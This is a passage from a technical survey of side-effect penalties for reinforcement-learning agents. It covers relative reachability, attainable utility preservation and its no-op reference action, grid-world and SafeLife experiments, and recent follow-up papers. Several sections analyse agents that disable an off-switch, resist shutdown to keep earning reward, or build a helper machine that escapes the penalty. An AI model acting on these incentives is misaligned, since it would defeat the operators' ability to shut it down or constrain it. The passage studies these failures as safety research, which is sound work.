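Whether the agent gains by offsetting depends on β. In the three-state version of Vase, the agent gives up a reward of 1 per step by letting the vase break and avoids β times the penalty for keeping it safe. With discounted relative reachability, that penalty is 0.0066, so offsetting is worthwhile only if β is above about 150. With the absolute version, the penalty is 0.67, so offsetting is worthwhile once β exceeds 1.5.

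Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

- States after completion can have side effects of their own. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore them. For example, a robot that saved the vase by jamming the belt and stopping the whole factory would collect the same reward.
- Many tasks have no clear moment of completion. The agent earns rewards along the way, as a cleaning robot does.
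- The agent would keep earning rewards after finishing, so it would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

They conclude that offsetting is still unsolved and that the field needs a new baseline. Their causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others, could help in tasks with a goal state. The agent would have to preserve the effects of the goal state but could undo everything else. In Vase, the rescue causes the vase to be intact later, so the agent mustn't break it afterward. Reaching the shop doesn't cause the door to be open, so the agent may close it. Somebody has to supply the graph, and it's unclear how to extend the idea to tasks without a goal state.

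Vika also offers a fallback for designers who can't change the reward in this way. If rewards are rare and come only for completing parts of the task, the inaction baseline can restart from the current state whenever the agent receives one. In Vase, it would restart when the agent earns its 50 points. From then on, the vase is safe on the floor in the baseline, and breaking it is a deviation. In the shop example, the agent gets no reward until it reaches the shop, so the baseline door stays closed on the way and the agent has a reason to close the real one. To catch delayed effects, the designer has to add inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode.

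Naiff and Goel propose a compromise that allows offsetting only for a short time. It compares a plan of several steps with the same number of no-ops, so the agent has a reason to undo temporary changes within that period, such as the open door, but not older ones. They consider this an advantage because other people may have made decisions that rely on an old change, and reversing it could do more harm than the change itself. However, the agent still ignores effects that arrive after the period ends, and it can still offset in unwanted ways within the period.

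The inaction baseline also has a practical difficulty. It depends on how many steps have passed since the episode began, so the state must include a clock for the penalised reward to fit an MDP. The stepwise baseline needs only the previous state. Vika suggests picking one random state from the inaction rollout and using it as the baseline throughout, or calculating a single penalty at the start by comparing a rollout of the agent's policy with a rollout of no-ops. She notes that the single penalty requires a model of everything the agent might do, while inaction rollouts require only a model of the no-op.

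### What the default is for

In a comment on Vika's post, Stuart Armstrong, who had proposed the inaction baseline with Levinstein, questioned the framework itself. He argued that the red-light example shows the need for knowledge about what matters to people, since killing a pedestrian is bad but making a pigeon fly off the road is fine. Vika answered that the example concerns the baseline, which should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect. The deviation measure, in Vika's view, should distinguish pedestrians from pigeons, because hitting a pedestrian removes more options than startling a bird.

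Koen Holtman doubted that an agent could match people's actual preferences by counting lost options, for example when choosing between driving over one human, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. Vika conceded that designers probably can't do entirely without knowledge of human preferences, but thought that agents might learn some of it from how people have arranged the world.

Armstrong also argued that the stepwise penalty makes agents inconsistent over time, in that an agent may give up reward to restrict its own later choices. His argument concerns penalties that depend on what the agent could achieve, so it isn't specific to one choice of no-op.

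Another commenter, adamShimi, asked whether a baseline should have a value, since the default is terrible in the red-light example and the agent should depart from it, while in other cases the default is good and the agent should preserve it. Vika replied, in line with the work on future tasks, that the baseline represents only what happens by default. Describing what should happen would usually require human input for each environment. Alex Turner, who helped develop attainable utility preservation, suggested an intermediate option in which a designer could train a simple, "dumber" policy to represent normal behaviour and use it in place of the no-op at each step.

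## Attainable utility preservation and its reference action

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue goals other than its task. Like relative reachability with the stepwise baseline, it compares the agent's action with doing nothing at every step. The no-op is part of AUP's formula, so replacing it with another action changes the reward even if the environment stays the same.

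### The penalty and its scale

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) observe that designers often get a reward wrong and correct it later. The correction comes too late if, for example, a factory robot has already broken expensive equipment. The robot should therefore preserve its ability to pursue the correct reward even before anyone has specified it.

Attainable utility preservation relies on the fact that damage usually hinders many goals at once. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor, and a broken machine interferes with every goal that requires something the machine could have made. An agent that stays able to pursue a varied set of other goals will often stay able to pursue the correct one too.

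The designer supplies these other goals as auxiliary reward functions, numbered 1 to N. Qᵢ(s, a) is the Q-value of action a in state s under auxiliary reward i. With ∅ for the no-op, the penalty is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|, where the sum runs over all auxiliary goals

For each goal, attainable utility preservation takes the absolute difference between the value of acting and the value of the no-op.

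The size of the Q-values is arbitrary, since doubling an auxiliary reward doubles them without changing the goal. Turner and colleagues therefore divide the penalty by

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

which is the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals if it waits. This requires auxiliary rewards above zero. The full reward is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is the task reward and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Loosely, λ expresses how wrong the designer thinks R might be.

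The formula uses the no-op twice, as the reference action in the penalty and as the unit of measurement in the scale. The penalty for the no-op is always 0. Turner and colleagues assume that every environment has a no-op "for which the agent does nothing", and don't define it further.

Qᵢ(s, ∅) is the value for an agent that does nothing for one step and then pursues goal i as well as it can, not for one that stays idle.

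The scale gives λ a fixed meaning when the agent reaches its goal and the episode ends. The agent can then no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, so all the Qᵢ for that move are 0. The penalty equals the scale, so a goal worth 1 earns 1 − λ. With λ = 0.67, the agent earns 0.33 for finishing. If λ is above 1, finishing earns a negative reward, so the agent never finishes.

### What happens when the reference changes

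In this invented example, a robot can wait, move left or push a crate. It has one auxiliary goal, whose Q-values are 10 for waiting, 9 for moving left and 4 for pushing. Only pushing earns a task reward, of 0.3, and λ is 0.67.

If waiting is the reference, the scale is 10 and the penalty for pushing is |4 − 10| = 6. Pushing therefore earns

0.3 − 0.67 × 6/10 = −0.102

Moving left earns −0.067 and waiting earns 0, so waiting is best. The table repeats the calculation with each action as the reference.

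| Reference action | Scale | Reward for waiting | Reward for left | Reward for push | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 0 | −0.067 | −0.102 | Wait |
| Left | 9 | −0.074 | 0 | −0.072 | Left |
| Push | 4 | −1.005 | −0.838 | 0.3 | Push |

Every row has the same transitions, task reward, auxiliary goal and λ, but the best action in each row is that row's reference action. Renaming the actions doesn't change the optimal values of an ordinary MDP, but it can change the AUP reward.

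A large enough task reward overrides the choice of reference. If pushing earned 0.5 instead of 0.3, it would be the best action in all three rows.

Changing only the scale can also change which action is best. Suppose waiting remains the reference and λ is 0.4. With a scale of 10, pushing earns 0.06 and is best. If the designer took the scale from pushing instead, the scale would be 4, pushing would earn −0.3, and waiting would be best.

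Dividing by the no-op's value also leaves the penalty sensitive to arbitrary constants added to the auxiliary reward. If the designer adds 1 to the auxiliary reward at every step and γ is 0.9, all three Q-values rise by 10, to 20, 19 and 14. The actions' ranking under this reward is unchanged, and the penalty for pushing is still 6 before scaling. But the scale has doubled, so with λ = 0.67 pushing now earns 0.099 and becomes the best action.

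To avoid this problem, Turner and colleagues suggest dividing by the penalty of "some mild action" instead. They prove that adding a constant to an auxiliary reward, or multiplying it by a positive one, then leaves the scaled penalty unchanged. If moving left is the mild action, the scale in this example is 1 whatever constant the designer adds. But the designer now has to choose a mild action as well as a no-op.

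### Five small tests

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grid worlds, each of which has one side effect for the agent to avoid.

| World | Side effect |
|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck |
| Damage | Bumping into a human who paces back and forth |
| Correction | Disabling an off-switch that would otherwise end the episode after two steps |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back |
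| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a human |

In every world the agent could move in four directions or take the no-op, and an episode lasted at most 20 steps. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell or, in Offset, for rescuing the vase. A hidden performance score also included a penalty of 2 if the side effect occurred.

For each trial, the program drew 30 random reward functions as auxiliary goals, each assigning every state a number between 0 and 1, so the goals contained no information about crates, humans or vases. The agent learned their Q-values over 6,000 episodes, acting entirely at random for the first 4,000. Even five random functions were enough for good results, which supports the idea that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals rise and fall together.

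Turner and colleagues then changed one design choice at a time. The full version of AUP plans nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. It uses the stepwise inaction baseline and adds rollouts, so it compares an action followed by no-ops to a sequence of only no-ops. The one-step version learns without a model and uses the formula above unchanged.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
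|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, full version | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, one step only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, counting losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

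Any of the penalties prevents the side effect in Options and Damage, where an agent without a penalty goes straight through the crate or the human. In the other three worlds, the result depends on the baseline. With the starting-state baseline, the agent stops the pallet in Interference, because the pallet was still on its way when the episode began. With the inaction baseline, it puts the vase back in Offset, the same behaviour Krakovna and colleagues had found with relative reachability.

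*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), a doctoral thesis that restates the method, treats each baseline as a different choice for the term Q(s, ∅). Each baseline also rests on an assumption about why the world is worth preserving. The starting-state baseline assumes that people have already arranged the world well. The inaction baseline assumes that processes under way at the start will arrange it well, and the stepwise baseline assumes that such processes keep responding to what the agent does. Turner wants the stepwise baseline to allow for people who react to the agent.

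The relative reachability agent in this comparison used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it used their baseline and also counted gains, but they didn't run that version. The results therefore provide evidence about the reference point and the treatment of gains, but little about whether Q-values measure impact better than reachability does.

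### Why one no-op is not enough for the off-switch

In Correction, the agent can reach its goal only by disabling the off-switch, and it has two steps in which to do so. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, with a reward of 1 for every step before shutdown. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch at the first step is worth

1 / (1 − γ) = 250

Turner and colleagues give the no-op at that step a value of γ / (1 − γ) = 249, nearly as high as the 250 for disabling the switch, because the agent could still disable it one step later. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1. It would be 250 if the comparison were with shutdown instead of the no-op.

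Dividing by the scale of 249 and multiplying by λ = 0.67 gives the cost of disabling the switch:

| Comparison | Cost of disabling the switch | Reward for finishing | Total, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One no-op, then full effort | 0.003 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| No-ops until shutdown | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.34 |

The total leaves out discounting and the small penalties for moving. It is positive in the first row, so the agent disables the switch and heads for the goal. In the second row, the agent does better by accepting shutdown. The same arithmetic is consistent with the finding that the one-step version leaves the switch alone only when λ exceeds 1, since finishing then earns nothing.

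The starting-state version fails for a similar reason. At the start the agent can still disable the switch, so its auxiliary Q-values are already high, and staying on hardly changes them.

The version that counts only losses fails because staying on is a gain compared with shutdown, so Turner and colleagues count gains too. They want an agent that accepts shutdown but has no incentive to shut itself down, and which of these applies depends on what follows a no-op. In Correction, an idle agent gets switched off, so resisting is the deviation and is penalized. If the agent instead stayed on unless it pressed an off button, the penalty would discourage pressing it.

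### SafeLife, where standing still has effects

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test for side effects. It uses the rules of John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of living and dead cells. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies, and all other cells stay as they are. Simple patterns can develop in complicated ways under these rules.

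SafeLife adds an agent that walks around the grid and creates or destroys cells. It earns reward for creating patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells, and then leaves through an exit. Green patterns have no effect on its reward but are often fragile, and the test is whether the agent leaves them alone. Some levels contain "spawners", which create yellow cells at random.

The agent also freezes the eight squares around it, so no cell there can be born or die. Without this rule, a single cell that the agent created would die before the agent could add another. The rule also lets the agent change a pattern by standing next to it.

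For example, three living cells in a horizontal row normally turn into a vertical row at the next step, then back again. If the agent stands two squares above the middle cell, the square between them is frozen, so when the agent takes the no-op, the upper cell of the vertical row is not born. That leaves two living cells, each with one living neighbour, and both die at the following step. The pattern would have lasted indefinitely without the agent, but it is gone after two no-ops.

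Here the no-op is a null input, but the agent still has an effect that it would not have had if absent. The AUP formula gives both no-ops a penalty of 0. A penalty could arise only at the step when the agent walked up to the pattern, and only if the auxiliary goals depended on the pattern.

### Baselines in a chaotic world

Spawners make it hard to say what would have happened without the agent, because the same starting state can lead to many different futures. Even without spawners, slight uncertainty about the starting state can make later states diverge. Wainwright and Eckersley therefore score side effects by comparing distributions of states. When the episode ends, they run the agent's world for 1,000 more steps and record how often each square holds a living cell of each colour. They do the same for a copy in which the agent took no actions.

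The score is the least effort needed to turn one of these maps into the other. Moving a cell by one square adds 0.20, moving it by five adds 0.76, and creating or removing one adds 1. Two chaotic regions with about the same density of cells therefore count as nearly the same. In random regions, though, two worlds the agent never touched still differ by about 10 per cent of the average number of random cells.

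This method is meant only for scoring, because it takes a lot of computation and an agent trained on the score would learn to pass this particular test. For training, Wainwright and Eckersley find a drawback in every baseline. These include offsetting and the penalty for natural change. A single inaction state also doesn't suit chaotic worlds, and the stepwise baseline may favour inaction when safety requires the agent to act, such as by keeping hold of a steering wheel.

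The starting-state baseline was tried because it needs no simulation. In worlds with spawners, it gave agents large penalties soon after an episode began, which discouraged them from starting new episodes. An agent with this penalty would rather destroy the spawners than let them create new cells.

In a chaotic world, both inaction baselines can also discourage every action, as in the weather example. Lindner and colleagues add that a weaker penalty allows real damage, and that the problem worsens as the agent gets better at predicting, because it foresees more of the small differences its movements make.

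AUP may suffer less from this than a method that compares states, because AUP compares expected returns. If moving changes which random cells come to life but not how well the agent could pursue its auxiliary goals, the penalty is small. An agent that could predict each cell exactly would lose some of this protection.

### AUP in SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied AUP to SafeLife, where levels have billions of possible states instead of dozens. Their reward is

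R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/N) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The penalty no longer includes the scale, so the no-op is used only once, as the reference, and the choice of λ depends on the size of the Q-values. In the crate example, λ would have to be 0.067 instead of 0.67 to give the same rewards.

The agent can do nothing (the no-op), move, or create or destroy cells next to it. It sees a window of 25 × 25 squares around itself.

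Random rewards for every state, as in the small worlds, would take far too long to learn here. Turner and colleagues instead trained the agent in three stages, with 5 million steps in total for most tasks:

1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learns to compress what the agent saw into a single number, and that number becomes the only auxiliary reward.
2. For 1 million steps, a second network learns the Q-values of this auxiliary reward.
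3. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent trains on the AUP reward, while λ rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

λ has to rise slowly because an agent that faces a heavy penalty at first chooses the no-op to escape it and never learns the task.

They compared AUP with PPO, the same learning algorithm without a penalty, on four tasks. For each task, they averaged the results over several random seeds and several randomly generated sets of eight levels.

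| Task | AUP's side effects, compared with PPO | AUP's reward, compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells, with spawners | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

The task with spawners is the best test of the reference because it is the only one of the four where the world changes even if the agent does nothing. A "naive" agent, penalized for any difference from the starting state, usually earned no reward there. In two of the still worlds, it caused fewer side effects than AUP but also earned less reward. Doing nothing in a still world preserves the starting state, so this agent's penalty closely tracks the side effects that the score measures.

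Surprisingly, a penalty can raise the task reward. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may happen to guide learning, as extra rewards sometimes do, but they didn't test this explanation.

The results also depend on settings whose effects nobody fully understands. AUP worked well with one auxiliary reward but worse with four or eight, although in the small grid worlds more auxiliary rewards had reduced side effects. With a final λ of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on their training levels, so the figures in the table don't show how well the caution carries over to new levels. In a separate test where every episode used a new level, AUP caused fewer side effects than PPO.

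A proof in the same paper explains why AUP tolerates changes that the agent can easily undo. If the agent can get from one state to another and back in at most k steps, and auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two states' values differ by at most

(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.97, the value used in SafeLife, the limit is 1 for k = 1 and 8.75 for k = 10, and it approaches 33.3 as the way back gets longer. The agent could therefore move crates with little penalty, while the naive agent received the same penalty for every changed square.

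Turner and colleagues list as an open problem that some environments lack a no-op. They also suggest that the agent could learn the difference Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅) directly instead of learning the two Q-values separately. This would save computation but still require a no-op.

### An agent with a helper

Critics of AUP have objected that, during an episode, the no-op can stop representing a world without the agent's influence. Suppose an agent builds a second machine that acts on its behalf. The no-op still sends no command, but the helper keeps working, so its activity becomes part of the reference and the agent receives no penalty for it. AUP also measures only what the agent itself could achieve, so a helper's abilities count only if they change the agent's own.

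One reply is that building the helper is itself an action, so the agent has to compare it with the no-op at that step. With rollouts, that comparison covers what the helper would do later, but only if the designer uses the same default for the single step and the rollout. Using different defaults can remove the restriction on the helper entirely, while using the same default brings back the incentive to offset, because the comparison then works like an inaction baseline.

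Another reply is to redefine inaction so that no time passes, and compare the state after each action with the state just before it. The reference then doesn't depend on what a helper does during a no-op. But the agent would receive a penalty when a goal's value changes only because time passes, and the definition doesn't discourage the agent from building a helper.

A baseline in which the agent never ran would exclude the helper, because nobody would have built it. Using that baseline in AUP would mean giving up the stepwise comparison that passed the Offset test.

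### What recent work uses as its reference

Researchers still use AUP's penalty but differ in what they substitute for the no-op. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) stays closest to the original. It uses the stepwise inaction baseline, with ∅ for inaction, and computes Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) for several value functions. It averages only the negative differences, so an agent receives no penalty for increasing a value. The version of AUP that counted only losses failed the off-switch test in 2019, so such an agent might also resist shutdown.

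In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), the penalty compares the expected value of each auxiliary utility under two beliefs about the state of the world. One of these utilities can be whether the off-switch is still within reach. The agent ranks its aims in strict order and pursues the task only among the actions that do best on every higher-ranked aim, including the penalty. A designer therefore doesn't have to choose λ, but no task reward can justify an action with a higher penalty. In the crate example, an agent that ranked the penalty first would always choose the reference action, since only that action has a penalty of 0.

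The reference could also be deferring to a person instead of a no-op. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy for settings where the agent can hand any decision to a human. The reference is the performance that would result if the agent always did so. The paper distinguishes this from the baseline in AUP, because Kosoy's reference is a standard for judging the agent's performance, whereas research on side effects uses a baseline to measure how much the agent has changed its environment.

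Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, change the reference action most explicitly. They keep AUP's sum of absolute differences but replace the Q-values with scores from a group of automated reviewers. Their reference is a function that assigns a "baseline action" to each state, which could be a no-op, a decision to defer, or whichever action does least harm by some known measure. They assume that the baseline action is always safe.

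They also drop the scale, because their method raises λ after a harmful outcome and lowers it after a harmless one. The aim is to keep the rate of harmful outcomes near a target that the user sets.

In one experiment, on software tasks, the baseline action was the least thorough of three proposed solutions. They compared this with three other ways of choosing it, with a target rate of 10 per cent:

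| Baseline action | Rate of harmful outcomes |
|---|---|
| The least thorough solution | 10.4% |
| The solution with the lowest penalty | 11.1% |
| The solution whose lowest reviewer score is highest | 9.8% |
| The solution with the highest average score | 10.7% |

All four rates are close to the target, and Overman and Bayati conclude that their method doesn't need a perfect baseline. This result concerns only the rate, however. Because λ adjusts to reach the target, two baselines could produce the same rate while leading the agent to choose different solutions.

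Their other experiment used text adventure games, which offer about five options at a time and have no no-op. The baseline action was the option with the fewest ethical violations, which could differ at every step. For comparison, they also ran an agent called "Always No-Op" that always chose this option.
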